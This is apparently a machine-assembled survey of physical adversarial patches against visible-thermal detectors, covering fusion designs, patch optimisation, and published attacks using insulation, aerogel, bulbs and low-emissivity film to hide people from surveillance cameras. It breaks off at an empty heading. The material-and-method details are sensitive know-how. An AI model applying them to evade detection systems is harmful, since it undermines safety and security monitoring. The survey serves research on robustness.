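# Adversarial patches against visible-infrared perception models

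## How visible-infrared perception works and what an adversarial patch does to it

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose content, shape or position an attacker optimises to make a vision model give a wrong output. The region is usually small and often represents something a person could print or build and put in front of a camera. Most research on these patches concerns ordinary colour cameras. Newer work concerns models that take a visible and a thermal infrared image of the same scene, for tasks such as surveillance, driving and analysing drone footage. A patch that disturbs only one image leaves the other intact, so the attacker needs a single object that disturbs both. This is hard because the two images depend on different physics.

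"Infrared" here means thermal, long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 7 to 14 micrometres. This excludes near-infrared cameras, which work at wavelengths just longer than red light and, like colour cameras, record mostly reflected light.

### What each camera records

A colour camera responds to wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. Objects at everyday temperatures emit practically nothing in that range, so nearly everything in the picture is sunlight or lamplight reflected off a surface. The camera stores red, green and blue values for each pixel, which depend on the illumination and on how much of each colour the surface reflects. Ink changes how much the surface reflects very effectively. In darkness, the picture is black.

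A thermal camera needs no lamp. Every object above absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and what reaches the camera from an opaque surface is the surface's own emission plus whatever it reflects from its surroundings. Two properties of the surface fix the emission: its temperature and its emissivity, which is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of an ideal black body's thermal radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. Asphalt has an emissivity of about 0.98 and silver about 0.02. The Stefan-Boltzmann law puts temperature and emissivity together:

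j = εσT⁴

Here j is the power emitted per square metre, ε the emissivity, T the temperature in kelvin, and σ a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The law totals the power emitted at all wavelengths, but the camera responds only to its own band, so the law gives the direction and rough size of an effect, not a pixel value.

People stand out in thermal images because emitted radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A person's outer surface at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 emits about 455 watts per square metre, while a wall at 20 °C with the same emissivity emits about 398. The person's surface is only 3 per cent warmer on the kelvin scale but emits 14 per cent more radiation, so the person appears as a bright figure on a darker background, day or night.

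Lowering a surface's emissivity can undo this without changing its temperature. An opaque surface that emits poorly also reflects well, so it partly mirrors its surroundings. Suppose the surroundings radiate like a black body at 20 °C, which emits 419 watts per square metre. The 30 °C surface with emissivity 0.95 then emits and reflects a total of 476 watts per square metre. With emissivity 0.5 the total is 449, and with silver's emissivity of 0.02 it is 420, which is barely distinguishable from the surroundings.

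Most thermal cameras record one brightness value per pixel and no colour. That value depends on the surface's temperature, its emissivity and the radiation it reflects. Ordinary printing changes these very little, so printed patterns look faint in infrared. A parked truck's infrared appearance also varies with the weather, the time of day and how hard its engine has been working, and an infrared pattern on its side would presumably vary too.

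### Why systems use both images

The clearest reason to add infrared to visible cameras is that visible images are poor at night. In *LLVIP*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2021) photographed streets between six and ten in the evening with a paired visible and thermal camera, then trained the YOLOv5 detector separately on each kind of image. (YOLO is a family of fast detectors that output boxes around objects in a single pass.) On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the detector reached 0.908 on visible images and 0.965 on infrared ones. The gap was wider on a stricter score that rewards tightly fitting boxes, with 0.527 for visible and 0.670 for infrared. The infrared results are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators could hardly make out people in the dark visible images, so they drew the reference boxes on the infrared images and copied them across.

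Annotations of aerial images provide similar evidence. For the drone dataset in *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) had cars marked separately in each image type, which produced 389,779 boxes in the visible images and 428,086 in the infrared ones. Infrared also helps against glare and fog, which is one reason visible-infrared detectors have spread, according to *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026).

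Infrared images also cause errors. They carry no colour, so rectangular objects can pass for vehicles when the camera looks down from above, and Sun and colleagues also describe "ghost shadows", warm-looking shapes where no vehicle stands. In street scenes, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Collaborative Representation Learning and a Large-Scale RGBT Benchmark for Crowd Counting*, found that heated walls and lamps light up much as people do in infrared, but that the visible image usually shows which is which. Conversely, a pillar or a blurry traffic light that looks like a person in the visible image tends not to in the thermal one. The case for using two cameras assumes that their errors differ, and a patch that causes errors at the same place in both images undermines that assumption.

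### Where the two images meet

A system can combine visible and infrared images at the input, in the middle of the network, or at the end. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) described all three options in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* and built two of them to detect drones.

*Early fusion* stacks the images before any network processes them. Red, green, blue and thermal values can form a four-channel image, but De Zan and colleagues replaced the blue channel with the thermal one so that they could use a standard three-channel YOLO detector. *Mid-level fusion* runs each image through its own first layers and merges the resulting feature maps, the grids of numbers in which a network encodes edges, textures and shapes. *Late fusion* runs two complete detectors and merges only their boxes.

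The crowd-counting network of Liu, Chen and colleagues is an example of the middle option. It has a visible branch, a thermal branch and a shared branch. After several layers, a module computes how the features of the visible and thermal branches each differ from the shared features, multiplies each difference by a learned weight at every position, and adds the result to the shared branch. The module then passes the updated shared features back to the other two branches. By the last layer, the features that determine the output combine information from both images in a way that is hard to separate.

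The benefit of fusion depends on the conditions. In tests by De Zan and colleagues on 100 validation images, a detector scored 97.0 per cent when trained on visible images alone, 89.8 on infrared alone and 97.8 on early-fused images. Fusion's lead over visible images was larger on the stricter score, at 56.2 to 48.8. In a separate comparison on 400 image pairs, early fusion scored 75.7 per cent and late fusion 72. Both sets are small, and the reported flights took place between nine in the morning and three in the afternoon, when colour cameras work best.

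Late fusion has the practical advantage of needing less precise image alignment. The two cameras sit side by side and have different lenses, so their images don't line up until software warps one onto the other. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a study of wildlife detection from the air, early fusion needed alignment to within a pixel or less, while late fusion only needed the boxes from the two detectors to overlap. Many more of the study's images would have been usable if it had used only late fusion.

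### One pedestrian, two kinds of system

For an attacker, the important distinction is between *fused models* and *paired detectors*. A fused model, used in early and mid-level fusion, is one network that takes both images and combines their features. Paired detectors, used in late fusion, are two separate networks that each take one image, and a rule merges their outputs.

Suppose a system with paired detectors records one pedestrian with both cameras. The visible detector outputs a box centred at horizontal position 100 with confidence 0.6, and the infrared detector outputs one at position 110 with confidence 0.9. The rule that De Zan and colleagues used merges boxes whose centres lie within 50 pixels of each other. The new centre is the average weighted by confidence, (0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 110) / 1.5 = 106, and the merged box keeps the higher confidence, 0.9. A box without a partner stays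 unchanged. If the pedestrian carries a patch that suppresses only the visible box, the infrared box remains at position 110 with confidence 0.9 and the system still reports a pedestrian, so the attacker has to suppress both boxes in the same frame.

Success rates on single detectors are therefore a poor guide to the joint result. Suppose a patch suppressed the visible box in 80 per cent of frames and the infrared box in 50 per cent. It would suppress both in 40 per cent of frames if the failures were independent, and in anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent if they were not. The joint result depends just as much on the merging rule. Some systems accept a box only when both detectors output it, so the attacker needs to defeat just one. This rule removes false alarms but makes the pedestrian easier to hide.

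A fused model produces one set of boxes for the same pedestrian, so there is no separate infrared box to fall back on. Clean infrared features may compensate for damaged visible ones, or the damage may spread through the shared layers. The outcome depends on the weights the network learned, so it can only be found by testing. Fused detectors also rely on the images being aligned. Zhu and colleagues point out that these detectors treat any remaining offset as a calibration error of the whole image, which leaves them vulnerable if a single object is out of place. An attack that defeats two separate YOLO detectors therefore does not necessarily defeat a fused one, and papers on the two kinds of test have very similar titles.

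### Tasks and datasets

*Detection* puts a box and a class label on each object. *Segmentation* assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. *Crowd counting* usually works through a density map, an image whose pixel values add up to the number of people. *Image fusion* combines the useful content of both inputs into one image, without labels, for a human viewer or a later detector. The last three are *dense prediction* tasks, which produce an output at every pixel.

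Image fusion is the least familiar of these. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Target-aware Dual Adversarial Learning and a Multi-scenario Multi-Modality Benchmark*, trained a network to generate the combined picture against two critic networks. One critic compares the brightness of warm objects in the combined picture with the infrared original, and the other compares the fine edges of the background with the visible original. A YOLOv5 detector then works on the result, and its detection error feeds back into the training of the fusion network. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to this contest between networks during training and has nothing to do with attacks.)

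The same handful of datasets recurs throughout the attack literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Main use in attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 28,439 aerial image pairs from day to night, with five classes of vehicle | Detection |
| LLVIP | 15,488 street pairs from 26 locations, mostly very dark, with pedestrians marked | Detection |
| M3FD | About 4,200 pairs in varied light and weather, with six classes including people and cars | Detection |
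| MF | Visible-infrared pairs for labelling every pixel | Segmentation |
| RGBT-CC | 2,030 pairs with 138,389 people marked, about half of the pairs taken in darkness | Crowd counting |

The size of M3FD is approximate because Liu, Fan and colleagues report 4,177 pairs with 23,635 objects in their introduction but 4,200 pairs with 33,603 objects in their description of the dataset. Alignment also varies across datasets. The LLVIP team registered its pairs using matching points picked by hand, while the DroneVehicle team corrected for the drone's movement and claims that most pairs are aligned.

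### The patch as an equation

Call the clean visible image X_vis and the clean infrared image X_inf, both h pixels high and w wide. A mask M of the same size holds a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the patch and a 0 everywhere else. X′_vis and X′_inf hold the patch's pixel values in each image. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization*, write the attacked pair as

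X_adv,vis = X_vis ⊙ (1 − M) + X′_vis ⊙ M

X_adv,inf = X_inf ⊙ (1 − M) + X′_inf ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original wherever the mask is 0, and the second inserts the patch wherever it is 1. If three neighbouring visible pixels have the values 50, 60 and 70, the mask is 0, 1, 0 and the patch value is 200, the result is 50, 200, 70.

Both lines use the same mask M because a single object disturbs both images and covers the same part of the scene in each. This assumes that the images are aligned. Otherwise, the mask would fall on the pedestrian's chest in one image and beside the arm in the other.

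The equation does not link the contents X′_vis and X′_inf, so on a computer an attacker could choose them independently. On a real surface, however, the material and temperature at each point together determine both the colour and the infrared brightness. The published attacks differ largely in how they handle this link. Some optimise only the shape, M, and not the colour. Others use an *RGB-to-infrared adapter*, a small learned function that predicts the infrared grey level of a printed colour. Zhu and colleagues use such an adapter and state that it learns an empirical mapping from paired images and does not reproduce the thermal imaging process.

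The attacker then searches for the patch that most degrades the model's performance. Against a detector, a typical objective is to lower the average confidence of all boxes around the target until they fall below the reporting threshold. A *universal* patch has to work across many images. Other methods compute a new patch for each image, which is easier but less useful against a street camera, because the camera captures a new image every fraction of a second.

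### What the attacker knows, and where the test takes place

A *white-box* attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which show the direction in which a small change to each pixel of the patch would increase the model's error. Repeating these small changes is efficient and, if the optimisation goes well, produces a patch close to the worst case for the defender.

*Black-box* attackers have no access to the target model's gradients, but they can attack it in two ways. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a substitute model and hopes that the target has the same weaknesses. In an *output-query* attack, the attacker submits patched images to the target and observes the outputs. Li and colleagues use the second method. Their search randomly recombines a set of candidate patches, submits the new versions and keeps whichever of the old and new versions did more harm,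 for up to 200 rounds per image. To run this search, the attacker needs the exact image pair in advance and many outputs from the model, which an outsider attacking a working surveillance system would seldom have.

Tests also fall into two kinds. In a *digital* test, researchers write the patch values into the image files, as the equation does. In a *physical* test, they make the patch, place it in a scene and record it with both cameras. Digital tests are easy to run and repeat, and can cover thousands of images, but they allow infrared values that no material would produce. Physical tests avoid this problem but tend to be small, and their results also depend on distance, viewing angle, lighting and, for the infrared image, the temperature that day.

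*Expectation over transformation*, or EOT, is the usual means of preparing a patch for those conditions. The attacker does not optimise the patch for one fixed view but for its average effect over random ones:

minimise over P the average, over random τ, of L(τ(P))

P is the patch, τ is a random combination of transformations such as rotation, scaling and lighting changes, and L is the attacker's loss, such as the detector's confidence when the transformed patch is in the image. A pattern that works head-on but fails at a slight angle has a poor average loss, so the search moves away from it. In practice, the attacker draws a few transformations at each step and averages the loss over them. Zhu and colleagues optimise their camouflage pattern under EOT so that it doesn't depend on a fixed placement or orientation. EOT makes a patch robust only to the variation the attacker includes. If a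 patch's surface warms up in the sun, for example, τ must include that warming, because random rotations don't account for it.

### Scores

The detection and segmentation scores are based on *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels and cover 150 in total, so their IoU is about 0.33.

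Under **mAP50**, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so the shifted box would count as an error. Each class gets a score that combines the fraction of reported boxes that are correct with the fraction of objects found, across all confidence thresholds. mAP50 is the average of these scores, so a detector that scores 0.9 on cars and 0.7 on buses has an mAP50 of 0.8.

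**mIoU**, the segmentation counterpart of mAP50, is the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, the segmentation network SGFNet scored 53.40 out of 100 with no attack. A lower mAP50 or mIoU after an attack means a stronger attack.

**GAME(k)** measures the error of a crowd count. It cuts each image into 4ᵏ equal cells, adds up the cells' absolute counting errors and averages the totals over all images. GAME(0) treats the image as one cell, so errors in different places can cancel. If four quarters of an image hold 10, 0, 5 and 5 people and the model counts 5 in each, GAME(0) is 0 and GAME(1) is 10. The version of Liu, Chen and colleagues' network that Li and colleagues attacked has a GAME(0) of 13.70 on clean images.

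**PSNR** and **SSIM** compare the patched image with the original, and papers use them to estimate how inconspicuous the patch is. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel difference in decibels, with higher values for smaller differences. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a mean squared difference of 100 gives 28.1 dB. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images. For the attacked crowd images, Li and colleagues report a PSNR of 25.65 dB in the visible image and 28.22 dB in infrared, with SSIM at 0.98 and 0.99. Even a garish patch could score almost as high on SSIM, because a circular patch with a radius of 40 pixels covers under 2 per cent of a 640 by 480 image and the rest is unchanged.

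Many detection papers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of targets that the attack makes the model miss, but they differ in how they count it.

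## Patches made for one camera, 2017 to 2023, and why they weaken against two

The first adversarial patches attacked image classifiers. In 2017 Brown and colleagues optimised a universal patch that pushed a classifier towards a label of the attacker's choice, even when the image was transformed, according to *InfraPatch*, a 2026 paper by Hu, Lu and colleagues on patches against infrared vision-language models. DPatch (2018) extended the idea to object detectors. Thys and colleagues (2019) then used an optimised pattern, printed on paper, to make the detector YOLOv2 miss people. They kept the pattern smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

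In all three cases the attacker optimised the patch's pixel values. That suits visible light, because a printer reproduces most of the detail in a digital pattern. Printers cannot reproduce a thermal image in the same detail, so infrared attacks developed differently.

### Bulbs, insulation and warm or cold blocks

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, first applied Thys and colleagues' method to greyscale thermal images. In digital tests, the patch lowered the average precision (AP) of a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector by 74.57 per cent. AP is the single-class score that mAP50 averages over classes. But the patch was a speckle of many grey levels, and they saw no practical way to produce it as heat, so they dropped it.

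They turned to small bulbs on a board. A bulb appears to a thermal camera as a soft round spot, and they found that a Gaussian function fits its temperature profile well:

g(x, y) = s · exp(−[(x − pₓ)² + (y − pᵧ)²] / 2σ²)

Here (pₓ, pᵧ) is the centre of the spot, s its peak and σ its width. Measurements of a real bulb fixed s and σ, so the optimiser could only move the centres. A patch with 22 spots therefore had 44 adjustable numbers, whereas a pixel patch has one for every pixel. Gradient descent moved the spots to lower the detector's confidence, averaged over random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness.

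In digital tests this patch lowered AP by 64.12 per cent, while a blank patch of the same size lowered it by 29.69 per cent. AP starts at 100 because the researchers treated the detector's output on clean images as ground truth. They also filmed people walking with the real board, 3 to 15 metres from the camera. The board with bulbs lowered AP by 34.48 per cent and a blank board lowered it by 14.91 per cent, so over two fifths of the physical effect came from covering part of the person.

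The board worked only from roughly the front. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, instead designed a pattern for a whole garment, a 20-by-20 grid that repeats across the cloth. Each cell is either insulated or not. An insulated cell looks dark to the camera because its outer surface stays cooler than the clothing around it. Gradient descent can't handle on-or-off choices directly, so the researchers gave each cell a probability of being dark and optimised the probabilities. Gumbel-softmax uses these probabilities to draw values that are close to 0 or 1 but still have gradients. For the attack, the researchers rounded each value to 0 or 1. During optimisation they also cropped and warped the pattern at random to imitate tailoring and folds.

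The optimised pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP by 87.7 per cent in digital tests and by 64.6 per cent on a real shirt. A random control pattern of the same kind lowered AP by 57.9 per cent digitally and 28.3 per cent on the shirt. Much of the digital effect therefore came from putting any high-contrast grid on a person, and optimisation mattered more in the physical test.

Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, also used insulation, but optimised the patch's outline and its location on the target. The material determined the patch's brightness, so it needed no internal pattern.

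HOTCOLD went furthest in this direction. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, attached warming or cooling material to people, which shows up in infrared as plain light or dark blocks. They optimised the blocks' size, shape and position. A three-by-three grid of zeros and ones describes each shape, and the loss adds a penalty whenever the total area grows:

loss = detector's confidence + λ × (increase in block area)

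Because the grid values are discrete, the attack used particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. Here it moved 100 candidate solutions through the space of possible shapes and positions, pulling each towards the best solution it had reached and the best that any candidate had reached.

Four optimised blocks, each on a grid whose side was 12 per cent of the person's height, cut YOLOv5's AP from 94.8 to 43.0 per cent. Four blocks in random, non-overlapping positions cut it only to 74.7 per cent. Placement hardly mattered once the blocks covered enough of the body. With six blocks at 16 per cent of the person's height, AP fell to 10.2 per cent for optimised blocks and 8.9 per cent for random ones.

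In the physical test, the attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time at one and two metres but only about 34 per cent of the time at greater distances, up to the test's maximum of four metres. Wei, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera's low resolution, which deforms the blocks. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes the same problem for infrared patches with fine stripes or grids. Work on infrared-only attacks still continues. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) optimises clothing patterns on three-dimensional models of the human body.

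### Why the second camera helps

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* that single-camera attacks fail against both cameras because a patch made for one may be nearly featureless to the other.

The physics gives an idea of how faint a print should be. Take two inks at temperature T, in surroundings at temperature T₀, whose emissivities differ by Δε. Counting both emission and reflection, they differ in total radiation by

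Δj = Δε · σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

If two inks have emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90, the print is at 30 °C and the surroundings are at 20 °C, the inks differ by about 3 watts per square metre, while the person's surface differs from the surroundings by about 57. The printed pattern therefore has about 5 per cent of the infrared contrast of the person wearing it, and it vanishes if the print cools to the temperature of its surroundings. This calculation uses assumed emissivities and treats the whole print as being at one temperature. In sunlight, dark ink can become warmer than light ink, and later two-camera attacks exploit this.

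HOTCOLD provides some experimental support. When Wei, Wang and colleagues varied the grey level of their blocks, the attack lost its effect as that level approached the body's. A printed sheet is not quite invisible in infrared, though, because it can cover warm parts of the body. It acts much like the blank board in the bulb experiment, which lowered AP less than half as much as the optimised board.

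In the reverse case, clothing worn over HOTCOLD's blocks hardly changes the infrared image but hides the blocks from a colour camera, so the visible image shows an ordinary person and no part of the attack.

Even if an attacker could choose the infrared values freely, a colour pattern would lose information when reduced from three channels to one. A common formula for converting colour to grey, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, gives 59.8 for a red of (200, 0, 0) and 59.9 for a green of (0, 102, 0), so a red and green check becomes almost uniform grey. A thermal camera doesn't apply this formula, but if a visible-light attack depends on contrasts between colours, those contrasts may also have no infrared equivalent.

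Paired detectors that accept a box from either camera still report the target when a patch fools only one of them, as in the earlier pedestrian example. The effect on a fused model depends largely on which image it has learned to rely on. If it relies mostly on infrared, as would make sense for dark scenes, a visible-light patch disturbs the less important input. But the model could equally rely on the visible image, and then the same patch might do serious damage.

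### A test on a crowd counter

Li and colleagues extended two patch attacks designed for visible-light crowd counters, APAM (2021) and PAP (2022), to visible-infrared input without changing their core optimisation. They tested both on BL+IADM, the version of Liu, Chen and colleagues' crowd-counting network described earlier, and compared them with a random patch and with their own attack, a black-box search for the best position and colours. In a separate experiment, they restricted their own attack to one image at a time. The table gives the GAME(0) error over 100 image pairs.

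| Patch | GAME(0) | Increase over clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.70 | |
| Random position and colours | 14.20 | 0.50 |
| APAM, adapted | 14.66 | 0.96 |
| PAP, adapted | 14.98 | 1.28 |
| Li and colleagues, visible image only | 21.36 | 7.66 |
| Li and colleagues, infrared image only | 36.92 | 23.22 |
| Li and colleagues, both images | 40.55 | 26.85 |

PAP and APAM barely did better than chance. The error on clean images has a standard deviation of about 20 across images, so a gap of less than one person between PAP and a random patch is weak evidence that PAP did anything useful here.

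The adapted visible-light patches failed even though they changed the infrared image. Its PSNR was 23.75 dB under PAP and 26.72 dB under APAM, compared with 28.22 dB under Li and colleagues' own attack, which worked. Measured by squared pixel differences, PAP altered the infrared images nearly three times as much as Li and colleagues' attack. PAP therefore failed because its patches had the wrong content, or were in the wrong place, for this network, not because they lacked an infrared counterpart.

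The visible-only row supports the same conclusion. That attack left the infrared image untouched and still increased the error by 7.66, about six times as much as PAP did by changing both images. Li and colleagues had optimised it against the fused model, which evidently mattered more than having a pattern in the infrared image.

The infrared-only attack achieved 86 per cent of the increase from attacking both images, which shows how unevenly a network can depend on its inputs. About half of the dataset's pairs come from dark scenes, which probably explains some of this imbalance. The increases from the two single-image attacks add up to 30.88, more than the joint attack's 26.85, so these results show no sign that disturbing both images at once has an extra effect.

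These results don't show that infrared is always the more vulnerable input. In the same experiment on a segmentation model, the visible-only attack left an mIoU of 6.97 and the infrared-only attack 7.56, so the visible attack was slightly stronger. Attacking both gave 6.69. However, a random patch reduced the model's mIoU from 24.41 to 6.99, so none of the three attacks was much stronger than a random patch. The three attacks also had almost the same effect on image fusion. They differed clearly only on crowd counting, and that result comes from one network and one dataset. The attacks were also digital, so the infrared-only patch didn't have to correspond to any real material.

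### Single-camera attacks with an infrared version

In their paper on CamoShift, an attack that also displaces the target in infrared, Zhu, Ming and colleagues report a comparison that is harder to reconcile with the idea that single-camera patches are inherently weak. They applied single-camera attacks to the visible image, then used their RGB-to-infrared adapter to generate the matching infrared patch. They optimised the patches on COMO, a fused detector, so the results on COMO are white-box. They also tested the patches on two other detectors, including C2Former, another fused detector, where the results measure transfer.

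The table shows part of the comparison on DroneVehicle. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the remaining mAP50, both in per cent. AdvCam is a single-camera attack that disguises its pattern as a natural texture, and CDUPatch was designed for two cameras.

| Attack | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 91.03 | – / 88.14 |
| DPatch, adapted | 5.85 / 86.63 | 5.34 / 84.52 |
| AdvCam, adapted | 60.15 / 70.05 | 53.74 / 67.22 |
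| HOTCOLD, adapted | 59.37 / 58.78 | 62.70 / 54.01 |
| CDUPatch | 56.60 / 68.90 | 54.54 / 42.53 |

AdvCam has a higher success rate than CDUPatch on C2Former, and HOTCOLD has a higher one on COMO. However, CDUPatch lowers mAP50 more in both cases, by about 1 point on C2Former and 11 points on COMO. The two scores can disagree because success rate counts only missed targets, while mAP50 also falls when a detector reports false boxes or ranks its boxes badly.

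The choice of score doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. HOTCOLD beats CDUPatch on C2Former on both scores. The full comparison covers four datasets and three detectors, and in eight of the twelve combinations at least one adapted single-camera attack has a higher success rate than CDUPatch. In seven of those eight, a single-camera attack beats CDUPatch on both scores. On M3FD with YOLOv8, for example, AdvCam succeeds 61.02 per cent of the time and leaves an mAP50 of 46.39, while CDUPatch succeeds 46.77 per cent of the time and leaves an mAP50 of 58.37.

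Zhu, Ming and colleagues attribute the limited effect of single-camera attacks to the other image, which they say preserves enough evidence to locate the target. That explanation is reasonable for a patch with no infrared counterpart, but the adapter had given every attack in this comparison a counterpart. Calling the adapted versions single-camera attacks is also odd. HOTCOLD's blocks originally worked through heat but here started as a pattern in the visible image, so the row tests how HOTCOLD chooses shapes and positions and has little to do with its materials.

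### Optimisation or the missing counterpart?

In another test by Zhu, Ming and colleagues, on DroneVehicle with COMO, a basic version of their patch succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time without the adapter and 53.1 per cent with it. Adding an infrared counterpart thus raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points, although the patch had a substantial effect without one.

A patch can appear in both the visible and infrared images and still fail. DPatch did so and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 3.28 per cent of a random patch on COMO. Wei, Huang and colleagues also found that success rates varied widely among such patches when they tested paired YOLOv3 detectors, one for each image. They combined HOTCOLD's grid shapes with their own search, which scores a patch by whichever of the two detectors it fools less. With the same number and size of patches,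 the grid shapes fooled both detectors in 30.83 per cent of images, while their own smoother, more flexible shapes did so in 83.33 per cent. The infrared-only method of Wei, Yu and Huang, with its loss adapted to two detectors, reached 58.33 per cent. All of these patches appeared in both images, so the differences must come from the shapes each method could find.

Patches from the single-camera period probably weaken against two cameras for two reasons. First, most of the physical patches show a useful pattern to only one camera, and further optimisation on that camera's images can't fix this. Second, only some of the optimisation methods adapt well to two cameras, and those need an infrared version and a two-camera model to train against.

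How well these patches adapt also seems to depend on who adapts them. In all of these comparisons, the researchers who proposed a new attack also adapted its competitors, and they had little reason to tune them as carefully as their own. This problem predates two-camera work: the bulb and clothing patterns lowered AP by 64.12 and 87.7 per cent in their original digital tests, but neither lowered it by more than 24.1 points when the HOTCOLD team ran them against a different detector.

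HOTCOLD's ranking changed just as sharply. Wei, Huang and colleagues found it much weaker than their unified patch on street images from LLVIP. Zhu, Ming and colleagues also used LLVIP and included an attack they call UNIPatch, which appears to be the same unified patch. On COMO, HOTCOLD succeeded 35.38 per cent of the time and UNIPatch 22.84 per cent. The two studies used different detectors and adaptation methods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which attack is stronger.

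## One shape for both images, 2022 to 2026

The first attacks on visible-infrared detectors used a separate pattern for each camera. A simpler approach followed in 2023, in which the attacker fixes the patch's material and optimises only its shape, because an outline, unlike a printed colour, can appear in both images.

### A separate pattern for each camera

*MAP* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022) presented the first physical attack on a person detector that uses both visible and infrared images. Its Multispectral Adversarial Patch placed a printed pattern, which disturbed the visible image, beside an arrangement of aluminium, steel and sandpaper, which disturbed the infrared image. These materials differ in emissivity, so a thermal camera records them as different grey levels.

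Left unrestricted, the optimisation would produce grey levels that none of the three materials has. MAP therefore adds a penalty, which the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) gives as

L_thermal = Σ min |p − g| + L_TV

Here p is the value of one pixel in the thermal patch, the minimum runs over the materials' grey levels g, the sum runs over all pixels, and L_TV is a smoothness term. If the materials appear at levels 40, 120 and 220, a pixel at 100 adds 20 to the penalty and a pixel at 120 adds nothing.

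Placing the parts side by side leaves each camera with only half of the patch's area. In *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023), Kim, Yu and Ro put both patterns in the same place by laying transparent low-emissivity film over a print. The film lets through about 70 per cent of visible light, while its thin metal layers emit little infrared. Two films, with emissivities of 0.06 and 0.4, and the uncovered print gave three infrared levels. For a surface at 30 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, these are about 422, 443 and 476 watts per square metre of emitted and reflected infrared, assuming an emissivity of 0.95 for the print. The film also dulls the printed colours, so they blended its colour into the covered parts of the visible pattern during optimisation.

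Both attacks targeted the same mid-level fusion detector, according to *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026). The detector builds on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage network that proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. In their white-box attack, Kim and colleagues lowered the region scores in the visible and infrared branches and the final person score. They averaged these scores over many images, so a single pattern had to work throughout the dataset.

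The table gives the detector's AP in digital tests on their own surveillance images and on the FLIR driving dataset.

| Attack | Surveillance | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 76.3 |
| Visible pattern only | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Infrared pattern only | 80.9 | 64.7 |
| MAP, same total size | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| MAP, twice the height and width | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Coating | 12.1 | 19.5 |

On the surveillance images, the visible pattern alone lowered the detector's score by 11.2 points and the infrared pattern alone by 13.5. Together they lowered it by 82.3, more than three times the sum. The ratio was similar on the driving images. In the crowd-counting test, by contrast, attacking both images had slightly less effect than the two separate attacks added together. The person detector could evidently make up for damage to either image as long as the other was clean. This is good evidence for the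 basic argument behind two-camera patches, although it comes from one detector.

MAP was weaker at equal size partly because the patch was too small, since it recovered most of its effect when its sides were doubled. Its original paper reported that AP fell by 90.79 per cent. The coating needed only a few infrared levels. AP fell by 59.2 points with two levels, 82.3 with three and 87.0 with ten.

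Kim and colleagues also made a full suit and filmed 5,400 frames of a person turning at 6.5 metres from the cameras, then standing at distances of 6 to 12 metres. They plot the success rate by angle and distance but give no overall figure.

### One material, one outline

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a patch without patterns, made of aerogel. This light insulating material appears white in colour images and, like the insulated cells of the infrared clothing, dark in thermal ones. In the patch equation given earlier, both contents, X′_vis and X′_inf, are therefore nearly constant, and only the mask M has to be optimised. Wei and colleagues took the values for the contents from colour and thermal images of aerogel.

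This solves the problem of linking colour to infrared brightness, but it removes most of the attacker's freedom because the patch has no internal pattern. The patch presumably works poorly on white clothing or on a coat whose surface is already cold.

A mask has thousands of pixels, and changing them independently would produce scattered specks. Wei and colleagues instead define the mask's outline with a ring of anchor points. A centripetal Catmull-Rom spline joins the points in a smooth closed curve, and the shape of each segment depends on four neighbouring points. The spline cannot form a loop or cusp within a segment. Setting the pixels inside the curve to one gives the mask M.

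Moving the points freely could still produce useless shapes, so each point has to satisfy three conditions:

- It stays within its own sector of the starting circle. The test uses the signed distances to the sector's two edges, whose product is negative only between them. This keeps the points in order, so the outline does not cross itself.
- It stays outside a small inner circle, where points would crowd together and leave narrow strips.
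- It stays inside a scaled version of the person's detection box, which keeps the patch on the body.

Wei and colleagues call this boundary-limited shape optimisation. The search uses *differential evolution*, which needs the detectors' confidence scores but not their gradients. It starts with 30 near-circular shapes for each image pair. To make a new candidate, it takes one shape and adds a fraction of the difference between two others. It keeps the better of the old and new shapes, and repeats the process for up to 200 generations or until both detectors miss the person. A single image pair can therefore require about 6,000 candidate shapes, each tested on both detectors.

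### Choosing between two uneven results

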